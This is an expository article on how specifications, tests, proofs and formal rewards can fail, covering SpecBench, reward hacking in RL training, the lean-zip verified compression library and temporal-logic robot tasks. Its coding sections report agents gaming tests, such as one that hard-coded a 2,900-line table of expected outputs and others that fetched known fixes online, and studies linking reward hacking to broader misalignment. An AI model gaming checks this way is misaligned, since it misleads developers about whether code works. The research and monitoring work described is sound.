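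A training experiment provides better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the checker. With the original check, the model's reward and its score on the renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. Then the reward kept climbing while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The weak checker therefore caused the shortcuts, though the experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model.

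The repair works because the designers knew that the trains' names should make no difference to a correct answer. It doesn't guarantee a good rule. A model could still list each eastbound train's full combination of colours, lengths and loads, and this list would still pass after the trains were renamed. To rule that out, the checker would have to limit the rule's length or test it on new trains.

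### Large programs and hidden tests

Coding agents can now write programs too long for anyone to review, so developers often rely on tests alone. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far this can mislead them. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. An agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. It can run these tests and revise its program repeatedly. A hidden set then tests combinations of the same features, which the specification also requires. The measure is

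gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The worst gaps, at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some small tasks were difficult and some large ones were easy to split up.

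In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure dropped it because the table scored higher.

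Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't use columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, but some of it may just reflect limited ability. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which supports that reading. In either case, a developer who sees only the visible score will overestimate how well the code works.

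Giving agents visible tests of combined features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler, as the agent struggled to meet many closely connected demands at once. Extra tests seem to help most when an agent can already do the work but has had no reason to.

Human supervision doesn't remove the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler with people overseeing the work, and the compiler passed a well-known set of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that accepts two. The tests used during development contained only valid programs, so none of them required the compiler to report an error.

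### Cheating on tests and behaviour elsewhere

Unit tests examine only the code, so an agent can also pass by editing the tests or finding the original fix online. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team found that agents retrieved the known solution in about 4% of training runs. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the reward favoured the behaviour.

The team added a monitor that reviews the agent's commands, network use and edited files, and reduces the reward for suspicious steps. A model acting as reviewer regularly looks for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. These are average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

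| | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the monitor | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Trained with the monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. But the figures depend on the monitor, and any shortcut it missed would count as an honest pass.

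Learning to cheat on tests may also make a model behave badly well beyond those tests. Zhang summarises *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, as finding that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned in this way. Zhang adds that ordinary weak tests may not have this effect, because a model whose code passes them despite an unintentional mistake hasn't practised cheating.

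*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in separate experiments. Misalignment scores rose at about the time the models learned to hack, and did not rise in training runs where they never learned. Inoculation prompting largely prevented the increase. In this method, the training prompt presents exploiting the tests as acceptable, on the idea that a model allowed to cheat has less reason to become one that cheats when it is not allowed to. Models trained this way had misalignment scores close to those of models that never hacked.

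The same paper tried to teach models this permission in advance by training them on artificial documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The models then stated this belief consistently, even in debate, but the training did not protect them from the wider misalignment.

Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole almost 100% of the time while the inoculation instruction was present, and almost never after it was removed. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), two of the four instructions tried left a model better at honest coding than it had been before training, even though it was trained only on answers written to fool the tests. A designer using the method still has to repair the tests to get a useful reward, and a later prompt that resembles the training instruction could bring the cheating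 back.

### What happens to qualities that the goal omits

METR's maintainers cared about readability, which the tests ignored. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about goals that leave out something people value. A state of the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the theorem makes these assumptions:

- People's utility U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute improves.
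- Resources are limited. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so any improvement uses up resources.
- The system's goal depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those it includes.
- The system eventually pushes its goal as high as the limits allow.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to do better on its goal.

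This might do little harm if the lowest value were tolerable. The main theorem shows that the harm has no limit if, for every number u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any goal that omits an attribute and any level of utility u, the system will eventually push utility down to u or lower, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without this condition.

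Suppose an agent has 16 hours for a programming job. A test score of a takes 2ᵃ hours and a readability score of b takes 2ᵇ hours, so 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 16. The developer values both scores equally, with utility U = a + b, but the agent's goal is only to raise a. The agent has already spent 4 hours on each score and has 8 hours left.

| Hours on tests | Hours on readability | Test score a | Readability b | Value a + b |
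|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 5.58 |
| 14 | 2 | 3.81 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| 15.75 | 0.25 | 3.98 | −2.00 | 1.98 |
| 15.94 | 0.06 | 3.99 | −4.00 | −0.01 |

The test score rises in every row. At first the developer benefits too, because the agent is using spare hours. After that, each gain in the test score reduces readability, and by the fourth row the developer is worse off than at the start. The best split, 8 hours each, would have been worth 6. If a style checker kept readability from falling below 0, the loss would stop growing at the fourth row.

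The theorem's condition holds here only because each additional point takes more hours than the last. If every hour were worth the same wherever the agent spent it, moving hours from readability to tests would leave the total unchanged.

Real test suites have a maximum reward, whereas the theorem assumes that the reward can always increase. Once a program passes every test, the agent has no further reason to sacrifice readability. But a pass-or-fail goal still gives the agent no reason to protect readability, and on hard tasks, where passes are rare, the pressure to sacrifice it can remain. Readability and test passes also don't always compete, since clear code is often easier to correct.

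A trained model may care somewhat about readability anyway, because of its other training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for this by modelling an agent with a fixed budget of effort that responds partly to its score and partly to what the designer wants. Suppose each has half the influence, the designer values tests and readability equally, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The agent would then spend 12.8 of its 16 hours on tests and 3.2 on readability, while the designer would prefer 8 on each. Under the paper's assumptions, qualities left out of the score never get more effort than the designer would prefer and usually get less, but the agent may still put some effort into them.

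One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the system from changing anything its goal doesn't mention. In the example, readability would stay at 2 and the agent would stop at the second row, with a value of 5.58. This remedy is hard to apply when nobody can list everything that should stay the same.

The other remedy is to keep updating the goal. In the second row, an extra hour on readability would add about three times as much value as an extra hour on tests, so the developer should tell the agent to work on readability next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can keep making things better if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to respond. Code review works similarly, because a maintainer who asks for a simpler version adds something to the goal that the tests left out. The agents in METR's study never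 got that second round of feedback.

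## Code proved correct: the lean-zip compression library

A proof of correctness covers every input to a program, not just the sample that unit tests check. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced such a proof for lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files. In April a researcher crashed the library with a 156-byte file. The proof covers only certain properties of part of the library, so the crash doesn't contradict it.

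### How a proof can cover every input

To prove a program C correct, someone first writes a contract for it. The precondition P describes the inputs C must handle, and the postcondition Q describes what must be true of the output. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if an input meets P and C finishes, the output meets Q. A separate proof can show that C always finishes.

Suppose a function called encode adds 1 to every byte of a file, with 255 wrapping round to 0, and decode subtracts 1 from every byte. The claim is that decode(encode(x)) = x for every file x. Nobody can try every file, but the claim can be proved in two steps. First, an empty file comes back unchanged because it has no bytes to alter. Second, assume that every file of n bytes comes back unchanged, and take a file of n + 1 bytes. Its first byte b becomes b + 1 and then b again, and the other n bytes come back unchanged by assumption.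 The claim therefore holds for files of 0 bytes, 1 byte, 2 bytes and so on.

"For every possible input" means every value of the stated type that meets the precondition. The proof treats encode and decode as mathematical functions, so it doesn't cover what happens if the computer runs out of memory halfway through.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, the programmer writes the contract and some hints, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, a person or a model usually has to write more of the proof.

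### The central theorem

De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes the project, which Kim Morrison ran at the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving, wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, a widely used C compression library. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress. Senjak (2018) had already verified an implementation of DEFLATE, zlib's compression method, in the proof assistant Coq, so the main novelty was that an AI did most of the work.

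In ordinary notation, the central theorem is that for every data and level,

if size(data) < 2³⁰, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data).

| Part of the Lean statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `data : ByteArray` | Any sequence of bytes, so any file |
| `level : UInt8` | Any compression setting from 0 to 255 |
| `data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024` | The file is smaller than 1 gibibyte, about 1.07 billion bytes |
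| `compress data level` | The compressed file |
| `= .ok data` | Decompression succeeds and returns exactly the original bytes |

The number of different files below the limit has about 2.6 billion digits, and the theorem covers all of them.

Accounts differ on the reason for the size limit. De Moura calls it a by-product of the proof, in which Claude capped the number of steps the program could take and chose a size limit that made those steps sufficient. *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of notes on Lean projects, describes it as a guard against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. Under the original theorem, a 2-gigabyte file might come back intact, but nobody had proved that it would. In a version of the theorem on Lean's slides from June 2026, the caller chooses the maximum output size.

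### Two functions that only copy

Now replace the library with these two functions:

compress(data, level) = data

decompress(x) = ok(x)

If compress returns its input unchanged and decompress returns ok of its input, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = decompress(data) = ok(data). The theorem therefore holds for every file, even without a size limit, and its proof takes one line. A developer could truthfully advertise that such a compression library has a proved round trip, even though it never makes a file smaller.

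The theorem connects the two functions but doesn't specify the compressed format. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's files, or that lean-zip can read theirs. It also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor could never have produced, which include most of what an attacker would send.

Adding "and the output is always shorter" would make the specification impossible to meet. There are 256 one-byte files but only one shorter file, the empty one, so no method can shorten all 256 and still recover them. A better addition would require the compressor to write valid zlib data, and the decompressor to return what the format prescribes for any valid data. Copying the input unchanged would fail that requirement. Whether the output is small enough depends on the files people compress, so developers measure it on examples.

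### What else the project proves and tests

*Why Lean?* lists several other theorems in lean-zip. Part of the list comes from Claude's reading of the code, so that part is weaker evidence than a statement readers can inspect themselves.

DEFLATE uses short codes for common symbols and long codes for rare ones. If A had the code 0 and B the code 01, a decompressor that read a 0 couldn't tell whether it was A or the start of B. One theorem rules this out for every valid choice of code lengths. Another shows that the part of the program that reads individual bits tracks its position correctly after every step. Others cover checksums, which detect damaged data, and round trips for gzip and raw DEFLATE, two closely related formats.

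The project relies partly on tests for compatibility with the original zlib. Copying would fail any test that decompresses a file made by zlib.

Some risks lie outside the functions. The project's page, kim-em's *lean-zip*, warns that after extraction creates a folder, but before it writes files there, someone with access to the machine could replace the folder with a link to another location.

### Gopinathan's fuzzing

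*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and also removed the links to the C version of zlib. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and they ran the code about 105.8 million times. It also used several tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 attack files by hand. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two other bugs.

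The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated this total with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total came to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It then allowed far more data than that to be written from a file, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean until then. Lean's developers had a fix under review when Gopinathan updated the post.

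The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program, a denial of service. The project had no theorems about the parser. The missing check also let the file reach the runtime bug, because the parser passed the impossible size to the runtime.

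On Hacker News, the commenter ctmnt (in a discussion started by bumbledraven, 2026) objected to the post's title because neither bug was in the proved code. The objection is correct, and Gopinathan's post also states that the bugs were outside that code. But people run the whole program, and an attacker can use a fault in any part of it. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) had introduced lean-zip to an audience with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That describes the theorems accurately, but listeners could easily have thought it covered the whole library.

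De Moura said in an October interview (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*) that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only the kernel. That is true of a theorem about a program, but someone who runs the compiled program also depends on the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware.

The absence of memory errors in the proved code is due in large part to Lean as a programming language, which prevents most such errors even in code without theorems. The original zlib, written in C, has no such protection. Release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* list a fault that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. The fuzzing mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, so it added little evidence about the round trip. Gopinathan also mentions a 2011 study of CompCert,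 a verified C compiler, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

### seL4 and the price of proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code conforms to a formal specification. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors. Users of lean-zip make similar assumptions and also rely on Lean's much larger runtime.

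According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Few projects could justify that much work on proof.

The ratio of proof work to coding work was not much better for lean-zip. *Why Lean?* reports that writing the decompressor took 4 AI sessions and proving it correct took 25. But here Claude did most of the work, and the whole project took about two months.

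The blog ImperialViolet describes a similar attempt on a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format. One theorem was about the table that the decompressor uses to move from state to state. Part of it was that, for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state. Several language models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

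Larger proofs have also become faster to write. According to Lean's slides, Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. This took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though nobody did the same work without AI to test the estimate. Sergey still had to devise the less routine proof strategies himself.

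### Writing the code, the proof and the contract

In some benchmarks, a model is given a specification and must write code and a proof that the code meets it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the vericoding benchmark, the source of the faulty "sort and remove duplicates" specification, as the largest for code, with more than 12,000 problems. When it came out in 2025, at least one of the tested models solved 82.2% of the Dafny problems, 44.3% of those in Verus and 26.8% of those in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports these rates and attributes the gap to the automatic solvers behind Dafny and Verus. Models have since become far better at proof, so the figures are more useful for comparing the languages than for judging what AI can do now.

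The task is harder when a model has only a description in ordinary language and must also write the contract. The VeriContest benchmark tests this in Rust. For 687 VeriContest problems, *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's own system, which uses Opus 4.7 and repairs failed proofs, reached 7.79%. The systems had different budgets, so these rates are only loosely comparable.

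Vempaty and colleagues also show that a high acceptance rate can mean little. They used Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny programs and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. On two harder benchmarks, about 90% of the accepted programs had none. Opus was probably imitating the example in the system's prompt, which had no postcondition either.

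For those programs, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the code always finishes, but not that it gives the right answer. Most of the code was fine, but the evidence for this came from HumanEval's standard tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, and the label "verified" added very little to it.

### Contracts that are too weak

A postcondition can also be too weak to rule out wrong answers. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its contract requires only a result of 0 or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets the contract.

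Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Weak contracts are a likely cause, though errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some failures.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, studied contracts directly. They had five models write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, using four different workflows, and examined 7,081 results that Verus had accepted. They made three checks:

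- whether Verus could prove the contract empty, because no input meets its precondition or every output meets its postcondition;
- whether the contract gave the right verdict on known correct and incorrect cases;
- whether Verus could prove that the contract and a reference contract imply each other.

Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed all three checks. Verus proved 104 contracts empty, and 23.6% of the results failed at least one known case. The true share of bad contracts is uncertain because more than half of the flagged results failed only the comparison with the reference. A failed proof attempt in that comparison doesn't show that the two contracts differ.

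In one example, the program should return a shortest list from a collection. The contract required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the result [9] would satisfy the contract.

A higher acceptance rate didn't reliably mean better contracts. With GPT-4o, 77.0% of one workflow's results were accepted, compared with 73.4% of another's. But 12.6% of the first workflow's postconditions were true of every possible output, compared with 0.4% of the second's. A developer who used acceptance as a training reward would favour the first workflow and might teach a model to write contracts that any output would satisfy.

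Tests can help by checking the contract instead of the code. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the verifier has to derive each test's expected result from the contract. For the list 5, 3, 7, it would have to prove that the answer is 7, which it can't do if the contract requires only that the answer be 0 or more. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract that allowed results it should have excluded. The code passed the verifier, but the tests revealed the flaw in the contract.

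Another method is to plant faults in the code and count how many the contract catches. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports scores of this kind for a function that swaps upper and lower case: 0.94 for an exact postcondition, 0.36 for a weak one and 0.09 for an empty one. The empty one scored above zero only because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check in one faulty version.

### Properties that are easy or hard to state

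Some useful properties have short, general statements:

| Property | Statement |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every read and write stays within memory that the program has reserved and not yet released |
| Round trip | decode(encode(x)) = x for every x |
| Equivalence | fast(x) = simple(x) for every x |

Memory safety can be stated in almost the same way for every program, so nobody has to explain what a particular program is for. Stating a round-trip property requires only naming two functions. Equivalence lets a slow, readable program serve as the specification for a fast one. De Moura recommends this approach because people can often write an obviously correct program more easily than an efficient one. But a fast program proved equivalent to a simple one will also reproduce any mistake in it.

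Other properties can be stated precisely, but proving them requires a more detailed model of the machine. Cryptographic code, for example, should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because otherwise an attacker who can time it might work out the key. To prove this, the model must include timing, which an ordinary description of the program's inputs and outputs leaves out.

Usability depends on the people who use the program, so developers have to watch them use it. Maintainability depends on what future programmers will find clear and which changes they will want to make. A program can check that functions are short, but METR's maintainers were looking for more than that. Fitness for purpose depends on the user's situation. Even a flawless compression library is of little use to a photographer whose image files are already compressed.

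### Reviewing the specification

AI can write specifications as well as proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that studied three existing codebases, chose properties and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. The agents also found real bugs in a drone autopilot, so at least some of the properties were worth checking. The number of theorems doesn't show whether the agents covered the properties that mattered most to each project.

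Specifications written by people also need checking. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their benchmark's reference contracts for review and found likely defects in 36. One of the 36 was missing a guarantee. Restoring it made the contract equivalent to 10 of the 11 model-generated contracts that had failed the comparison with it, so those 10 had been correct.

Proof still saves reviewers a lot of work. *Why Lean?* cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of the proofs in a Lean project need no human review if people trust Lean's checking and its mathematical library. In lean-zip, a human expert decided what to prove. A reviewer could skip the thousands of lines of proof, but would still need to notice that copying the input unchanged would satisfy the central theorem and that the archive parser has no theorem.

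## Robot tasks written in temporal logic

A contract for a program relates its output to its input, but a robot's task usually also depends on what happens along the way. A robot that knocks over a shelf before delivering a box hasn't done its job. Temporal logic lets designers write such requirements as exact formulas that a program can check against a recorded run. But many natural formulas apply to a future with no end, and no fixed amount of training can guarantee that a robot has learned to satisfy them.

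### "Eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles"

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has to move boxes around a warehouse without hitting anything. To train it with ordinary rewards, a designer must choose how many points to give for a delivery, how many to deduct for a collision and whether to pay for partial progress. These choices mix up what the robot should do with what will help it learn. In temporal logic, the designer can write the task as

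eventually g ∧ always ¬o

Here g means "the robot is at the target", o means "the robot is touching an obstacle", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". At each step, a labelling function determines whether g and o are true. In a simulator it can use the robot's exact position, but on a real robot it has to rely on sensor data.

The formula belongs to linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking software. It has four main operators:

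| Operator | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| next p | p is true at the following step |
| eventually p | p is true at this step or a later one |
| always p | p is true at this step and every later one |
| p until q | q is true at this step or a later one, and p is true at every step before that |

Now compare two runs of the warehouse robot:

| Step | Good run | Bad run |
|---|---|---|
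| 0 | Neither g nor o | Neither |
| 1 | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | Neither | g: at the target |
| 3 | g: at the target | Neither |
| 4 | Neither | o: touching an obstacle |
| 5 onwards | Neither | Neither |

The good run satisfies the formula because g is true at step 3 and o is never true. The bad run reaches the target sooner, but its collision at step 4 violates "always ¬o", and no later action can make the run satisfy the formula.

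Someone watching the good run knows by step 3 that the robot has satisfied "eventually g", but can never confirm "always ¬o", because a collision could still happen. A single collision refutes "always ¬o", but no amount of waiting refutes "eventually g", because the robot might still arrive.

Designers can combine the operators to describe more complicated routines. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. "Keep returning to office 1" becomes "always eventually office 1", since at every step another visit must still be to come. The reverse order, "eventually always office 1", would require the robot to enter the office at some point and never leave.

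### From a formula to a reward

A program can check the warehouse formula without storing the whole run. It needs only an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of states, which changes state according to what is true at each step. Three states are enough here:

| Current state | If o is true | If g is true and o is false | If both are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Failed | Arrived | Searching |
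| Arrived | Failed | Arrived | Arrived |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In the bad run, the automaton is in Searching for the first two steps, in Arrived for the next two, and in Failed from then on. In the good run, it enters Arrived at step 3 and stays there. An endless run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton reaches Arrived and never leaves.

The simplest way to turn this into a reward is to fix the number of steps, H, and give a reward of 1 at the end if the automaton is in Arrived and 0 otherwise. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that, for a task of fixed length, the policy (the robot's rule for choosing actions) that maximizes this reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. The policy receives the automaton's state along with the robot's own observations, so it can depend on how far the task has progressed. A single reward at the end gives little guidance,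 so designers often add smaller rewards for progress.

Converting a formula into a reward can introduce mistakes. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) recounts that a 2014 proposal, the first to train agents on such formulas without a model of their environment, turned the formulas into automata that gave out rewards. Five years later, other researchers found cases in which the translation was wrong.

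The warehouse formula never mentions a box, so a robot that arrives empty-handed satisfies it. If the robot can sense whether it is carrying a box, the designer can write "eventually (carrying ∧ g)" instead. Otherwise, some part of the system has to record whether the robot picked one up.

### Fetching coffee, then delivering it

In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed building rewards directly out of automata. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and some of its transitions can end the task. One rule determines the next state from the current state and whatever is true at that moment, and another determines the reward. In their example, a robot on a grid has to collect coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations, which would break.

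| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Anything else, including reaching the office | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

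Suppose the robot passes through the office, collects the coffee and comes back. The first visit to the office changes nothing, because the machine is still in "no coffee yet". Reaching the coffee moves the machine to "has coffee" but gives no reward. The second visit to the office ends the task with a reward of 1. If the designer had attached a reward to the office square instead, the robot would have received it on the first visit and had no reason to fetch coffee.

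The learning algorithm can read the machine's rules, so it can learn more from each step. When the robot walks into the office without coffee, the algorithm can calculate that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in the state "has coffee", and learn from that too.

The machine gives the robot a reward of 0 both for breaking a decoration and for wandering around forever, so if the coffee were out of reach, the robot would have no reason to avoid the decorations. A pass-or-fail formula has the same weakness. The designer could deduct a point for each broken decoration, but would then have to decide how many decorations a cup of coffee is worth, which is the kind of choice that using a formula was supposed to avoid.

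### What a reward on single states cannot express

A standard reward depends only on the robot's current state and action. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that such a reward can't express the task of going to a place and coming back, because the right direction at any point on the path depends on whether the robot has already reached the place. Adding that information to the state solves the problem. In the coffee task, for example, a standard reward works if the state is the pair (robot's position, machine state).

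Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), prove that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind. One of their examples has the following structure. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it shows either a red or a blue light. Its task is to always show one colour in the first room and the other colour in the second, either way round. Let r₁ and b₁ be the total rewards it would earn in the first room from always showing red or always showing blue there, and let r₂ and b₂ be the same for the second room. If both acceptable behaviours earn the highest possible total, M, then

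r₁ + b₂ = M and b₁ + r₂ = M

Adding these and regrouping gives

(r₁ + r₂) + (b₁ + b₂) = 2M

Neither bracket can be more than M, so both must equal M. Showing red in both rooms, or blue in both, therefore earns as much reward as doing the task properly. In temporal logic, the designer can join the two acceptable patterns with "or". A designer limited to ordinary rewards could still reward only one of the patterns, but that would rule out the other.

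Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Fewer sets had a matching reward when the acceptable behaviours differed more from each other. The paper also gives an efficient procedure that finds a matching reward if one exists and reports when none does. But the designer has to know the environment exactly, because a task can have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

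Automata have finitely many states, so they can't count without an upper limit. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) tested a task in which a simulated agent must do one errand any number of times and then a second errand the same number of times. An automaton that counted only up to 15 needed 137 states. Even without counting, the automaton for a formula with n basic facts can in the worst case grow double-exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds 4 billion when n is 5.

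Brozovich and colleagues therefore replaced the automaton with a neural network that predicts, from the run so far, whether it will satisfy the specification. The agent's policy uses the network's internal features as its memory of the task. On the counting task, the agent learned to do each errand nine times in four of five training runs, but only once in the fifth. With the best automaton-based method, it managed two. An exact rule still judges each finished run, so the network's mistakes can't make a failed run count as a success.

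### Whether people write goals correctly

An exact language helps only if people can use it to write what they mean. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared two ways for people without AI expertise to instruct a robot: a goal, which was a list of facts that should be true at the end, with no temporal operators, and a reward, which was a table of scores. In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot or self-driving car and tried to write the goal and the reward that would produce what they saw. Another 15 saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos it would lead to.

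| What participants did | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the instruction (15 people) | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Wrote it after videos that marked when facts stopped being true (5 people) | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Wrote it for one task, with scores for facts alone (15 people) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicted the behaviour (15 people) | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Rani and colleagues conclude that people specify and interpret goals and rewards about equally well. The last three rows fit that conclusion, but in the main writing task people did much worse with goals than with rewards. They often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", when the robot had put it down by the end, so in effect they described the steps of the task. A temporal formula could have expressed those steps, for example "eventually holding the suitcase, and later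 the suitcase is at its destination", but the study did not test whether people could write one.

Participants still strongly preferred writing goals to writing rewards. About 87% found goals easier to write, and in the main study writing a reward took roughly 1.8 times as long. This preference is therefore poor evidence that people will write goals correctly. The groups were too small and the tasks too simple to show that the two methods are equally reliable.

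### A failure that never appears in training

Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of causing a collision each time the robot takes it. The chance of seeing no collision in 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More than a third of the time, then, the training record would look exactly like that of a perfectly safe action. Over an endless run, however, the safe action satisfies "always ¬o" with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0, because 0.999 multiplied by itself again and again shrinks towards zero. A much smaller risk leads to the same result:

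| Length of run | No collision, if the risk is 0.001 per step | No collision, if the risk is 0.000001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90.5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 steps | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.0045% | 99.0% |
| Endless | 0% | 0% |

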